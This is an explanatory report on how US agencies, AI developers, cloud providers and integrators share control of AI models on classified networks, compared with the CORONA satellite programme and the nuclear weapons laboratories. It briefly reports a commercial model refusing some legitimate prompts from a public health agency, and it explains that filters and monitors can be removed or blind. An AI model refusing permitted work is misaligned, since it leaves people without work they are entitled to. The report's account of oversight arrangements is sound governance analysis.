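# How governments, AI developers and cloud providers share control of sensitive AI systems

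## The parties, the system and the ways to control it

Governments now use large AI models for work ranging from routine paperwork to secret intelligence. They seldom train those models and often don't own the data centres that run them, so a public agency shares one system with several companies. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks, which carry secret information and are kept separate from the public internet. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, counted seven companies. Three days later Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, counted eight, adding Oracle. The companies do different work. OpenAI trains models, Oracle and Amazon Web Services rent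 out computing, Nvidia designs chips, and Google both trains models and rents out computing.

Four parties matter most. The agency is the government customer. The developer trains and owns the model. The cloud provider supplies the data centres and software the model runs on. The integrator is a contractor that builds the model into a government system, and the developer often supplies the model through the integrator's contract. When something goes wrong or two parties disagree, the practical questions are who can see what the system is doing, who can change it, who can stop it and who is accountable for it.

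### One request, from the analyst and back

Suppose an analyst at a military command wants to know which units moved near a border last week. She uses a government computer on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for information classified Secret. The government owns the computer, runs the network and approved her account.

Her question goes first to an application that an integrator built. Palantir, a defence software company, has been the integrator for Anthropic's model Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes the company as the partner that hosts Claude inside secure military networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and had no connection to weapons.

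A model trained on public text has no information about last week's reports, so the application searches the agency's own files and adds the relevant passages to the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it can leak classified data without anyone noticing. In Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, Ron Wilcom, who works for a government contractor, describes how the search can retrieve a document above an analyst's clearance and the model can summarise it for her, exposing classified data even though she never opened the document. Wilcom proposes tagging every passage with its classification and checking the tags against the reader's permissions. The agency owns the documents, but the integrator may well own the code that performs this check.

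The enlarged prompt then goes to the cloud provider's machines, which hold a copy of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. The developer owns them as intellectual property, though none of its staff need to be in the building or connected to it. The provider's chips compute an answer, surrounding software may score or filter it, and the application shows it to the analyst. By then the question has passed through the property of four owners. Wilcom argues that the log of each query should record who asked what, which model ran, what data the search retrieved and which filters applied.

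The contracts can follow a different path from the data. An agency may pay an integrator that has its own agreement with the developer, so the developer's terms reach the agency through the integrator.

### Six kinds of control

The table splits "control" into six powers, because people arguing about these systems tend to treat it as one thing. The first two columns apply to any system. The last column gives the usual position for a request like the analyst's, which differs for other systems.

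| Kind of control | What the holder can do | Usual holder on a US classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | Run the model, copy it or train it further | The developer, plus whoever hosts the deployed copy |
| Approving or replacing a model version | Decide which version runs and when it changes | The agency approves; only the developer can supply a new version |
| Granting user access | Open and close accounts, and decide which data each user reaches | The agency, often through the integrator's software |
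| Seeing prompts and logs | Find out what people ask and what the model answers | The agency; the host may see operating logs |
| Setting permitted uses | Say what the model may and may not do | The agency within the law, and the developer by contract |
| Shutting the system off | Stop the service for one user or for all | The agency and whoever runs the machines |

A party can have one of these forms of control without the others. The best-documented example comes from litigation over Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic set limits on use by contract, but it could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter a model or shut it down after deployment. Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new version before approving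 it, and Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests. These findings rest largely on Anthropic's own sworn statements, which the government did not contest.

The cloud provider can store the model's weights and control the power supply without having any say over which questions an analyst asks. The agency can close every account at short notice, but it cannot retrain the model or work out from the weights why it answers as it does.

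A party may also have a power that it cannot use quickly. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. Getting security approvals for the replacement is slow, and so is retraining the people who had learned the old model's faults. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that even for unclassified work, the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product only after months of security testing. When the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to remove Anthropic's products, it gave its offices 180 days. On 11 September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the classified part of the job was still unfinished.

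Some of these powers are of little use alone. A developer that sets permitted uses but sees no logs depends on the customer's honesty, or on a leak, to learn of violations. An official who can switch a system off but has no record of what it is doing won't know when to use that power.

### Who secures what in a cloud

Cloud providers and their customers were dividing duties under an arrangement called "shared responsibility" long before the industry hosted language models. The division depends on what the customer rents. A customer that rents bare computing (infrastructure as a service) relies on the provider for buildings, hardware and the software that splits one machine among many tenants, and must secure whatever it builds on top. A customer that rents a finished application (software as a service) leaves nearly everything to the provider but still manages the settings and user accounts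 and decides which data to put in.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) assesses cloud services for the Pentagon, and its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets the requirements for providers. A companion document, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025), covers the government customer's side. Under the provider guide, if company A runs its application on company B's infrastructure in company C's data centre, the requirements bind all three. The company with the Pentagon contract is "ultimately responsible for complete compliance", even if it is an integrator that owns none of the machines. Customers have duties too. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* makes its approvals conditional on customers using a particular Google configuration product and a paid support plan.

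Under DISA's rules, the Pentagon owns whatever its users put into or create in the service, and the provider may use that data only as the contract allows. The provider owns its operating logs unless the contract provides otherwise, and shares them on the contract's terms. Stored data should be encrypted with keys that only the Pentagon controls, so that an office can make the data unreadable by destroying the keys, without the provider's help. Prompts in a running machine's memory need other protection, because a conventional model has to work on readable text.

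These rules concern data and machines, and do not easily fit a model that a third company trained. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has begun to address this. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) treats the developer as a separate kind of supplier, whose audits should cover the choice of training data, validation and testing. A developer can ignore this guidance unless a contract or regulator requires it.

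### FedRAMP and the Impact Levels

Two US schemes govern which cloud services an agency may use. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, certifies for the whole federal government that a commercial cloud service has been through a standard security review. This saves each agency from starting its assessment from scratch, but the agency still decides for itself whether to use the service. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people had mistaken a "FedRAMP authorization" for government-wide acceptance of risk. The rules that took effect on 4 July 2026 therefore use the term "certification" instead, with most enforcement due to start from January 2027.

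The same rules replaced the labels Low, Moderate and High with Classes A to D. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, matches B, C and D to the three old labels and describes A as a new class for companies working toward a higher one. FedRAMP cautions against reading the classes as grades of security, because they reflect how much a provider must disclose and report. But FedRAMP also says in its July 2026 notice (FedRAMP, 2026) that Class C replaces Moderate, and most buyers will probably keep reading it that way.

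FedRAMP does not cover classified information. The Pentagon adds its own scale, the Impact Levels, which DISA numbers 2, 4, 5 and 6.

| Impact Level | Information admitted | Separation | Provider's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and some unclassified information of low sensitivity | Reached over the internet; any customer may share the cloud | No citizenship restriction |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to protect | Strong virtual separation from other customers | US citizens, nationals or other "US persons" |
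| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal tenants only, physically separate from all others | As at Level 4 |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Dedicated, closed infrastructure in an approved facility, reached through SIPRNet or another approved circuit | US citizens with at least a Secret clearance |

One company can hold approvals at several levels for different products. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists its ordinary eastern and western US regions at Level 2, its GovCloud at Levels 4 and 5 and a separate Secret Region at Level 6.

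Approval takes two steps. DISA first grants a provisional authorisation to a specific service, never to the company as a whole. An official in the office that wants the service then issues an authority to operate, accepting the risk to that office's information. DISA can revoke the provisional authorisation, though it describes this in its guide as "an extreme measure". The government therefore has a way to stop the service here too, through a slow legal process.

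The May 2026 announcement referred to Impact Levels 6 and 7, but DISA's 2025 guide has no Level 7. The guide leaves everything above Secret to other Pentagon policies and directs readers to the intelligence community's own clouds. "Level 7" is presumably shorthand for networks classified above Secret, but the public rules don't define what is allowed on it.

### Clearances and air gaps

A company needs a facility clearance before it may hold classified information, and its employees need personal clearances before they may see any. DISA will not authorise a Level 6 service outside government premises until its facility is cleared, and a company cannot get that clearance without a contract that calls for classified access. This favours incumbents, because a newcomer has to win such a contract before its service can be authorised. Developers also go through vetting. Anthropic's Top Secret facility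 clearance took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Staff at Level 6 need at least a background investigation sufficient for a Secret clearance, and a deeper one if their errors could do harm across the government. Even a cleaner in the server room needs an investigation or an escort. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a Level 6 service that is operated by cleared US citizens and connects directly to SIPRNet. Clearance requirements limit what a company can learn about its own product, because an engineer who trained a model but has no clearance can't read the classified prompt on which it failed.

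An air-gapped system has no network connection to the public internet. DISA requires Level 6 infrastructure to be "a closed self-contained environment", with its management systems inside too. A software company therefore can't monitor and adjust its product in the usual ways, by receiving usage data over the internet and remotely patching the product or switching it off. A new model version has to come through an approved transfer. Wilcom notes that air-gapped regions get new AI services and security improvements later than commercial regions.

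An air gap does not protect against insiders or against flaws already in the model's weights. The cloud provider's cleared administrators still run the machines, and authorised users can still misuse the model. Some sensitive systems also have no air gap. According to DISA's guide, commercial clouds approved for Levels 4 and 5 remain reachable from the internet even when the Pentagon connects to them over private lines. So even if a developer cannot reach a model at the Secret level, it or someone else may still be able to reach one on an unclassified military service.

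### What the contract forbids, what the model refuses, what a filter blocks

When officials or journalists say a model "can't" be used for something, they may mean any of three limits, which fail in different ways.

A usage policy is a set of contract terms that prohibit certain uses of a model. It does not change the software, so it cannot stop the model from answering a forbidden request. To enforce the policy, somebody has to discover the breach and then complain, sue or end the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the policy for the Pentagon's use of Claude was "a purely contractual limit."

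A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. This tendency is part of the model's weights, so it operates wherever the model runs, even on an air-gapped network with no one monitoring its use. Training doesn't set exact rules, so a model may answer some requests it should refuse and wrongly refuse others. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using a version meant for the general public, and no contract term was in dispute. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

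A filter is separate software that reads what goes into a model or comes out of it and can block either. Whoever operates the filter can tighten it, loosen it or turn it off without touching the model's weights. The developer operates the filter on its own servers, but inside a classified network the operator is more likely to be the host or the agency, so the customer's side may be able to remove it. Monitors are easily mistaken for filters. Claude Gov has a monitoring safeguard that gives prompts a risk score, but the safeguard cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

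### Principals, agents and what the contract leaves out

A principal gives a task to an agent, who usually knows more about the work. The agency is a principal when it hires an integrator, and the integrator is a principal when it buys computing from a cloud provider. The cloud provider may also owe duties to the developer whose weights it guards. It then has two principals whose interests can differ, which economists call common agency.

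Residual control is the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover. No contract for a technology this new can list every use, model version and emergency. This right can move from the provider to the customer without any change of equipment, as a distinction in DISA's guide shows. The provider dictates the technology and operating procedures in an ordinary cloud service, but the customer dictates both in what the guide calls a "managed IT cloud service", even when the same company runs a copy of the same product.

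A party's legal right to control a system can also differ from its practical ability to do so. Suppose a developer withdraws a model version and the contract does not specify whether it may. An agency running a copy inside its own closed network can keep using it during the legal dispute, but an agency that reaches the model through the developer's servers loses access the same day.

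## CORONA: a spy satellite run by the CIA, the Air Force and private firms

CORONA was the first US satellite programme to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. Each satellite wound its exposed film into a capsule and dropped the capsule over the ocean, where an aircraft tried to catch it as it parachuted down. President Eisenhower approved the programme in February 1958, and the last of its 145 launches came in May 1972. The CIA was responsible for the camera and the Air Force for the rockets, while private firms built the hardware. For much of the 1960s, the CIA and the Air Force fought over which of them could give the orders.

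Richelson (2003), in *Civilians, Spies, and Blue Suits*, reconstructs that fight from declassified files and interviews. The CIA, one of the two sides, produced the other detailed account, *Corona Program History Volume II Governmental Activities* (1976).

### Dividing the work in 1958

The Air Force was already developing a reconnaissance satellite, later named SAMOS, which was meant to scan its film in orbit and radio the pictures down. Eisenhower's intelligence advisers wanted a stopgap because the satellite was running late and they expected the U-2 spy plane to become too vulnerable to fly over the Soviet Union. So the Pentagon publicly cancelled one part of the Air Force programme, and the CIA restarted it in secret, using a cover story about scientific launches.

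The CIA could buy things quickly, by methods not open to an ordinary military office, and it was good at keeping purchases secret. It also wanted a role in the programme to make sure the satellite served its own intelligence priorities. Richard Bissell, who had managed the U-2 for the CIA, took charge of CORONA. The Air Force general Osmond Ritland served as his deputy, as he had on the U-2.

Under the plan the White House approved in April 1958, the CIA supervised the camera's development, bought it covertly and handled security. The Air Force's missile division supervised the rocket and spacecraft and managed launch, tracking and recovery. The Pentagon's new research agency, ARPA, had general oversight of the vehicle and paid for the boosters.

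Lockheed, the prime contractor, built the upper stage and assembled the payload (the camera and film capsule) at a plant in Palo Alto, California. Itek, then only a few months old, designed the camera and had Fairchild build it. General Electric made the capsule, and Eastman Kodak supplied and developed the film. The government's contracting officer used an alias to sign the main contract with Lockheed.

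Under that contract, technical direction was "the joint responsibility of several agencies", but it would come mainly through an Air Force project officer. The officer could decide anything on the spot except matters "of major importance", a term the contract did not define. In practice Bissell ran the programme through monthly meetings with the suppliers, although the contract could easily be read as putting the Air Force in charge. From 1959 the CIA also kept its own representative at the Palo Alto plant.

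At first the CIA's instructions to Itek had to pass through Lockheed. In 1961 the CIA signed separate contracts with Lockheed, Itek and General Electric, partly to gain more control over the project. At about the same time the Air Force gave Lockheed a contract to engineer the system as a whole, so Lockheed now answered to the CIA for the payload and to the Air Force for the overall system.

### Eleven failures and a recovered capsule

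By 1 May 1960 the programme had attempted eleven launches, eight of them carrying cameras, and all had failed. That day the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, and Eisenhower had to stop flights over Soviet territory. CORONA's first film came back on 19 August. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Coldest Warriors* quotes Albert Wheelon, later the CIA's head of science and technology, comparing the effect on analysts to a floodlight in a dark warehouse.

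The CIA history attributes CORONA's success to the experienced U-2 staff, the leadership of Bissell and Ritland, and Bissell's skill at getting approvals and money from the top. A study of the origins of satellite reconnaissance by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which took over the programme in 1961, describes the effort as a model of cooperation between government and industry in a crisis. Both agencies were assessing their own work, so their praise needs some discounting. The planners had expected an operational system around June 1959, so the first film was more than a year late. Itek delivered cameras late and over budget, and General Electric at one stage rejected two heat shields for every one it kept.

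The lack of an alternative also did much to keep CORONA going. SAMOS, the rival satellite, never became operational. When ARPA moved to cancel four of CORONA's twelve planned flights to free money for an Air Force programme, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, appealed to the Pentagon and the White House. A three-month review concluded that SAMOS would not be ready in time, and the White House extended CORONA. If SAMOS had been on schedule, CORONA might well have ended in 1959, given its record.

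### Four agreements in four years

After CORONA succeeded, the CIA and the Air Force each wanted to control what had begun as a stopgap. James Killian and Edwin Land, two of the scientists who had advised Eisenhower, wanted a partnership that would outlast the people who had started it. In July 1961, Joseph Charyk, the Air Force's under secretary, drafted a plan for a National Reconnaissance Office that would manage all spy satellites and overflights and whose existence would be secret.

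Charyk preferred to make Bissell director and himself deputy, though he listed among the plan's drawbacks that it depended on "mutual understanding and trust of the two people in charge". Dulles refused to let a CIA officer command Pentagon staff and take the blame for a fiasco, so the agreement of September 1961 made Charyk and Bissell joint directors and left them to divide the work between their agencies.

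Bissell resigned in February 1962, after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. His successor on reconnaissance, Herbert Scoville, did not have Bissell's rapport with Charyk. A second agreement, in May 1962, made Charyk the sole director of the NRO, responsible for the technical management of every programme. But the CIA kept running its existing covert projects, including CORONA, so Charyk had to answer for work that he could not fully direct.

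Scoville insisted on the title of CIA representative to the NRO, because a deputy would have to take Charyk's orders. The two also fought over money. Charyk would release funds only project by project, while the CIA wanted its whole allocation without conditions and meanwhile paid for NRO work from other accounts. By late October they had stopped speaking. Richelson attributes some of this hostility to a misunderstanding. John McCone, who had replaced Dulles, kept overruling deals that Scoville had made. Charyk didn't know about McCone's role and thought Scoville was acting in bad faith.

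The third agreement, in March 1963, heavily favoured the Pentagon. It made the NRO an operating agency under the defence secretary, and the NRO's director could assign technical tasks to either side and reassign them as he saw fit. A month later the NRO also gained control of the money. According to the CIA history, the Air Force now had "virtual control over all CIA programs". Those words also appear in a paper that Wheelon wrote in May 1965 to argue for the CIA's position, a draft of which the NRO has released, so the judgement comes from one side of the dispute. It describes the text of the agreement fairly well, but not how the CIA acted over the next two years.

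### Wheelon against McMillan

Brockway McMillan, an engineer from Bell Labs, succeeded Charyk in March 1963. He followed the new agreement literally and began moving CORONA's technical direction to the Air Force. Scoville resigned in April. McCone offered Scoville's job to Wheelon, then 33, who at first turned it down, saying there was no point in screwing "another light bulb into a shorted-out socket". He told McCone that the CIA should either leave satellites or compete with the Air Force, the way the country's second nuclear weapons laboratory competed with its first. McCone chose to compete and this time gave the full support he promised.

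Wheelon and McMillan already disliked each other, and each had doubted the other's honesty since McMillan refereed one of Wheelon's scientific papers. But they also had a substantive disagreement about CORONA. After CORONA and two related programmes failed repeatedly in 1963, McMillan argued that he could not be responsible for the missions' success without authority over the rocket, spacecraft and payload together. In October he told McCone that the head of the Air Force's satellite office in Los Angeles would become the single point of contact with the contractors. Wheelon replied that most of the failures came from rockets and upper stages that the Air Force already managed. The CIA history's figures support him. Of sixteen launches that year, two failed because of the booster and seven had trouble with the upper stage, while three had capsule or camera faults.

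McMillan's case was stronger than that count suggests, because when a camera, a spacecraft and a rocket have different managers, somebody has to decide which part to change if they don't fit together. But he had not shown that his own office would do this better. In December, McCone warned him that he would "liquidate the NRO if necessary" to keep the Air Force from absorbing the project.

The contractors were caught between the CIA and the Air Force. McCone complained that major firms no longer felt free to discuss problems with the CIA unless the Air Force agreed. McMillan complained that the CIA had told Lockheed not to communicate with him. In August 1964, without the CIA's consent, McMillan ordered that contractors be told to take technical direction from the Aerospace Corporation, a company that worked for the Air Force. His office ended Lockheed's contract for directing the system's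 engineering and asked the company to sign a narrower one with the Air Force. Lockheed, aware that its customers were fighting, avoided signing but carried on with the work. Within weeks, McCone and Deputy Secretary of Defense Cyrus Vance agreed to leave the contracts unchanged until they had settled who managed what.

In March 1965 the dispute turned to data from satellites in orbit. McMillan alleged that the CIA was withholding information about the payload that the Air Force needed to launch and recover it. Marshall Carter, McCone's deputy, answered that the CIA immediately passed on everything relevant to bringing a capsule down. McMillan then asked for all the basic telemetry (the measurements a satellite radios to the ground) and the calibration data. Carter refused, because he would not let an agency with no responsibility for the payload set up its own team to diagnose it. This account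 of the meeting is Carter's own, and he recorded it as a win. His case was weak, because an office that must decide when to bring down a capsule has good reason to check the CIA's summary against the raw data.

*Management of the National Reconnaissance Program 1960-1965*, Perry's internal history of the NRO, titles its chapter on this period "Years of Acrimony". Before leaving office in April 1965, McCone told Wheelon to write the CIA's authority over the payload into the contracts with Lockheed, General Electric and Itek. McCone also proposed abolishing the NRO.

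### The settlement of August 1965

Vance and William Raborn, McCone's successor, signed the fourth agreement on 13 August 1965. Under it, the defence secretary kept ultimate responsibility for the NRO and the final say on its budget. The CIA's director set the priorities for what the satellites photographed and how often. An executive committee of Vance, Raborn and the president's science adviser approved the programme, allocated research money and decided which agency developed each new camera or sensor. If they could not agree, the defence secretary decided. The NRO's director attended the committee's meetings but had no vote.

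An earlier version of this committee had existed since at least 1964. McMillan had complained that it pushed nearly every question up to busy people who seldom met, and that the agencies ignored many of its decisions. The new committee had a White House member and a rule for breaking deadlocks. The agreement also assigned the CIA to improve CORONA's camera and develop the camera for its successor, and the Air Force to develop the spacecraft, capsules and boosters. Designers were to give the sensor's needs priority when fitting the parts together.

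McMillan, whom Vance had dismissed that summer, objected that the text was vaguer than the 1963 agreement about the director's powers and would cause new friction. He was partly right. The new agreement still left unclear who managed CORONA as a whole. In June 1966, the new NRO director, Alexander Flax, issued a directive that put the Air Force's satellite office in charge of the complete system and the CIA in charge of the payload. Aerospace Corporation engineers could see all the payload contractors' data but could not influence decisions purely about the payload. Flax expected the two sides to interpret the directive differently and told them to bring him any dispute they couldn't settle in the field.

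The table applies the six kinds of control to CORONA. A satellite has no weights or prompts, so the second column gives the nearest equivalent.

| Kind of control | In CORONA | Before August 1965 | Under the 1965 agreement and 1966 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | Having the hardware | Lockheed assembled payloads for the CIA; the Air Force had the rockets and launch sites | Much the same, now in writing |
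| Approving or replacing a version | Approving design changes | Informal under Bissell; disputed from 1962 | The CIA for the payload, the Air Force for the rest; the committee for new systems |
| Granting user access | Clearing people to know about the programme | The CIA; at first Bissell approved each person himself | The CIA's director still guided security policy |
| Seeing prompts and logs | Seeing payload telemetry | The CIA, which passed on what it thought the Air Force needed | Both agencies |
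| Setting permitted uses | Choosing targets and launch dates | An interagency board set requirements; the NRO scheduled flights, over CIA objections | The CIA's director set priorities and frequency |
| Shutting the system off | Cancelling flights or projects | Whoever controlled the money: ARPA in 1958, the NRO from 1963 | The NRO's director, under the committee's review |

The biggest change was in telemetry. Flax separated the right to see data from the right to act on it, which Carter had treated as inseparable, so the Air Force's engineers could check the payload without taking control of it.

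The firms had less formal power than AI developers have now. Government bodies chose the targets, and no supplier had limits on use comparable to those Anthropic wrote into its contracts for Claude. But Lockheed had knowledge that neither agency could replace quickly, which is presumably why it could leave a contract unsigned and keep its place in the programme.

### How much did trust matter?

The people who worked on CORONA before 1962 remembered it fondly. According to an official history that Richelson quotes, the Air Force's project office found its dealings with the CIA "relaxed, friendly" and decisions unusually quick, and its officers saw no reason to create the NRO. Relations broke down within months of Bissell's departure. This could be read as evidence that trust had made the programme work and that formal structures spoiled it.

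Whether a satellite worked depended mostly on how far the engineers had got in fixing its faults, rather than on how well the partners got along. The eleven straight failures came while Bissell and his Air Force partners were on good terms. In 1962, the year Charyk and Scoville stopped speaking, all seventeen stereo-camera payloads reached orbit and the programme recovered fourteen of them. The run of failures in 1963 did coincide with the worst of the feud, but so did six perfect missions between June and September 1964, when McMillan was trying to replace Lockheed as the system's engineer.

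The early years also had more conflict than people remembered. During the money disputes of 1958, Bissell wrote that he would "never again assume any responsibility" for a major programme without reasonable control over its funding. He could work around his lack of control because he had the CIA's reserve fund and access to the White House. Scoville had the same kind of job but could not count on his own director's support.

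Trust saved time because Bissell and Ritland could start work without first negotiating who would prevail in every kind of dispute. In 1958 that was probably the right choice. But they left the contract's clause on technical direction ambiguous, and their successors spent years arguing over what it meant. Because of the quarrel, the CIA and the Air Force for a while paid Eastman Kodak under two similar research contracts. The quarrel also delayed the last major upgrade to CORONA's camera, by six months according to the CIA history. The upgrade got its final approval only in April 1966, along with the new management plan.

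That history describes cooperation after the settlement as excellent. The new rules probably helped, but by then McCone, Carter and McMillan had all left, and the CIA had put a more diplomatic official between Wheelon and the NRO. The two agencies kept competing to build the next generation of satellites. Nautilus Institute's *The Higher Management of Pine Gap* describes "interminable bureaucratic struggles" into the mid-1990s between the CIA and the NRO over one of these, an eavesdropping satellite.

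## The US nuclear weapons laboratories: government property run by contractors

The US government owns its three nuclear weapons laboratories, but private organisations supply the staff and management, an arrangement officials call "government-owned, contractor-operated". The firms that built CORONA, by contrast, used their own plants as well as their own staff. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosives, while Sandia, based in Albuquerque, engineers most of the other parts of a weapon. The arrangement dates from 1943, when the Army planned to put the scientists at Los Alamos in uniform. Some of the physicists it most wanted objected, so the University of California became the scientists' employer instead.

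### Who owns, who employs and who pays

The federal government owns the land, buildings, computers and nuclear material. It also owns the weapons designs and test data, which US law treats as secret from the moment someone produces them, no matter who employs that person. An operator that loses its contract therefore leaves with no designs to sell and nothing comparable to an AI developer's weights.

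The scientists work for the operator, so civil service pay scales and hiring rules don't apply to them. The government reimburses their wages and nearly all the operator's other costs. When the contract changes hands, most of the staff keep their jobs under the new operator, so the expertise stays at the laboratory.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency inside the Department of Energy, sets the programme of work and pays for it with money from Congress. The NNSA and the Pentagon, which deploys the weapons, agree on what the weapons must do. The contractor running each laboratory decides how to do the work, and an NNSA office at the site supervises the contractor. Every year the three laboratory directors give their own written assessments of whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and the secretaries of energy and defence must pass these to the president unchanged.

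Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government covers an operator's liability if a nuclear accident harms the public. It also pays to clean up its own sites. In 1988 Congress allowed the Department of Energy to fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, but it exempted several by name, including the University of California and AT&T. Congress did not end the exemption until 2005, and then only for new contracts. So an operator mostly risks its fee, its reputation and the contract.

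The operator earns a fee on top of its reimbursed costs. Part of the fee may be fixed, and the rest depends on how NNSA scores the year's work. Under some contracts, an operator that scores well also has its term extended by extra years without a new competition, which can be worth more than one year's fee.

### A university, a telephone company and a consortium

The government has tried very different rewards for running these laboratories.

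| Operator | Laboratory and period | Yearly fee | Owners' status |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California | Los Alamos, 1943 to 2006 | Less than $10 million in its last years | Public university |
| AT&T, through its subsidiary Western Electric | Sandia, 1949 to 1993 | None | Commercial company working without profit |
| Los Alamos National Security | Los Alamos, 2006 to 2018 | At first up to about $79 million | Three commercial firms and the University of California |

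The University of California ran Los Alamos for six decades, and for most of that time it had no competitor for the contract. Its fee was tiny compared with the laboratory's budget, which had passed $2 billion a year by the end, but the university gained prestige and close ties to a great deal of research. Scientists liked having an academic employer. Officials in Washington came to see the university as a poor manager of security and money, especially after 1999, when the laboratory dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist suspected of passing secrets to China. Lee later pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling classified information. In 2003, after another scandal, this time over purchasing, the Department of Energy decided to open the contract to competition.

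AT&T took on Sandia because President Truman asked it to. It charged no fee, and it brought in managers and engineering methods from its Bell telephone business. But it had reason to want the government's goodwill for the rest of its business. In January 1949, a few months before Truman's request, the Justice Department had sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of AT&T. The company's defence work became one of its main arguments for staying whole, and the Pentagon supported it until the case ended in 1956 with Western Electric still part of AT&T.

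Martin Marietta, which soon became part of Lockheed Martin, took over Sandia from AT&T in 1993. Unlike AT&T, it took a fee, which gave it more reason to lobby to keep the contract. In 2015 the Lockheed subsidiary that ran Sandia paid about $4.8 million to settle allegations that it had used federal money to lobby for an extension of its contract without competition.

In June 2006, a consortium of the University of California, the engineering firm Bechtel and two other companies with experience in nuclear work took over Los Alamos. The Department of Energy hoped that industrial managers would improve safety and security, and that a larger fee would motivate them to do so. The contract ran for seven years, and the department could extend it to as many as twenty if the consortium earned good yearly scores. Because the new operator was a private company, it owed New Mexico sales taxes that the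 university had not paid, and the government reimbursed those too.

These three cases can't settle whether profit improves or worsens the work, which economists have studied more generally. The laboratories had different jobs, and the consortium inherited the university's buildings, most of its staff and some of its problems. But the consortium's record includes a serious accident, which shows how far a large fee protected the government.

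### The drum that burst in 2014

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant stores plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work in a salt bed about 650 metres under the New Mexico desert. A different contractor from the one at Los Alamos ran it for a different office of the Department of Energy, but two of the companies in the Los Alamos consortium were also partners in that contractor.

The waste at Los Alamos included nitrate salts left over from purifying plutonium. Nitrates release oxygen and make other materials burn more readily. Some of the drums also held liquid, which workers had to soak up before shipping. The laboratory's specialists had recommended an inorganic absorbent, a mineral that would not burn, but the written procedure called for an organic one. A subcontractor's crew followed the procedure and packed hundreds of drums with cat litter made from wheat, which put fuel and an oxidiser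 in the same drum. The laboratory was also in a hurry. After a wildfire came close to the storage area, it had promised the state that it would move its most exposed waste by the end of June 2014.

On 14 February 2014 one of the drums, number 68660, heated up and burst underground, about two weeks after it arrived. The ventilation system carried some contamination to the surface. According to the Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015), 21 people tested positive for low levels of internal contamination, and monitors found traces of plutonium and americium beyond the site.

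The department had an independent technical team study the chemistry and an accident investigation board examine management. The team concluded that this one drum was the source and that its contents were incompatible, according to a Department of Energy (2015) fact sheet. World Nuclear News' *Procedural errors led to WIPP release, say investigators* (2015) reported that the board faulted both contractors and federal offices and found that the release was preventable. The consortium had not properly implemented the conditions of its hazardous waste permit, and the federal offices in Los Alamos and Carlsbad had not made sure that anyone competent reviewed the repackaging procedure.

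The repository accepted the drum based on records of its contents, because nobody there could easily check the chemistry of a sealed drum. The people packing it could see the litter, but their written instructions told them to use it. The specialists who understood the danger did not have the final say over the procedure. Several organisations could have stopped the shipment, but each could reasonably assume that another had checked the mixture.

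The repository took no new waste for almost three years. Estimates of the cost range from about half a billion dollars to more than $2 billion, depending largely on whether they include a new ventilation system and the extra years the site must stay open. The department also settled New Mexico's claims by agreeing to spend about $74 million, mostly on roads and water projects.

NNSA paid the consortium about $6 million for the 2014 financial year, out of a possible $63 million or so. It also withdrew a one-year contract extension that the consortium had already earned. After further safety problems, the consortium failed to earn another extension in 2015, and the government put the contract out to competition. Triad National Security took over as operator in November 2018. It is owned by the non-profit research organisation Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California.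 The University of California had also belonged to the consortium that lost the contract.

So the consortium gave up some $57 million in fees for that year, at most about a tenth of what the accident cost, and taxpayers covered most of the rest. The penalty was heavy for a company whose income was the fee, and the other laboratories' operators probably noticed it. But it came too late to prevent the accident. For more than a year before the drum burst, the consortium had been shipping waste on schedule, which would have looked like good performance to anyone who wasn't examining the mixture.

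### Two sets of supervisors

Congress created NNSA in 2000, in response to the Wen Ho Lee affair, to run the weapons programme with some independence from the rest of the Department of Energy. NNSA stayed inside the department and under its secretary, but other department officials could not give orders to its staff. The department kept its own offices for safety, security, purchasing and legal matters, and NNSA built up similar ones, so a laboratory could have to answer to both.

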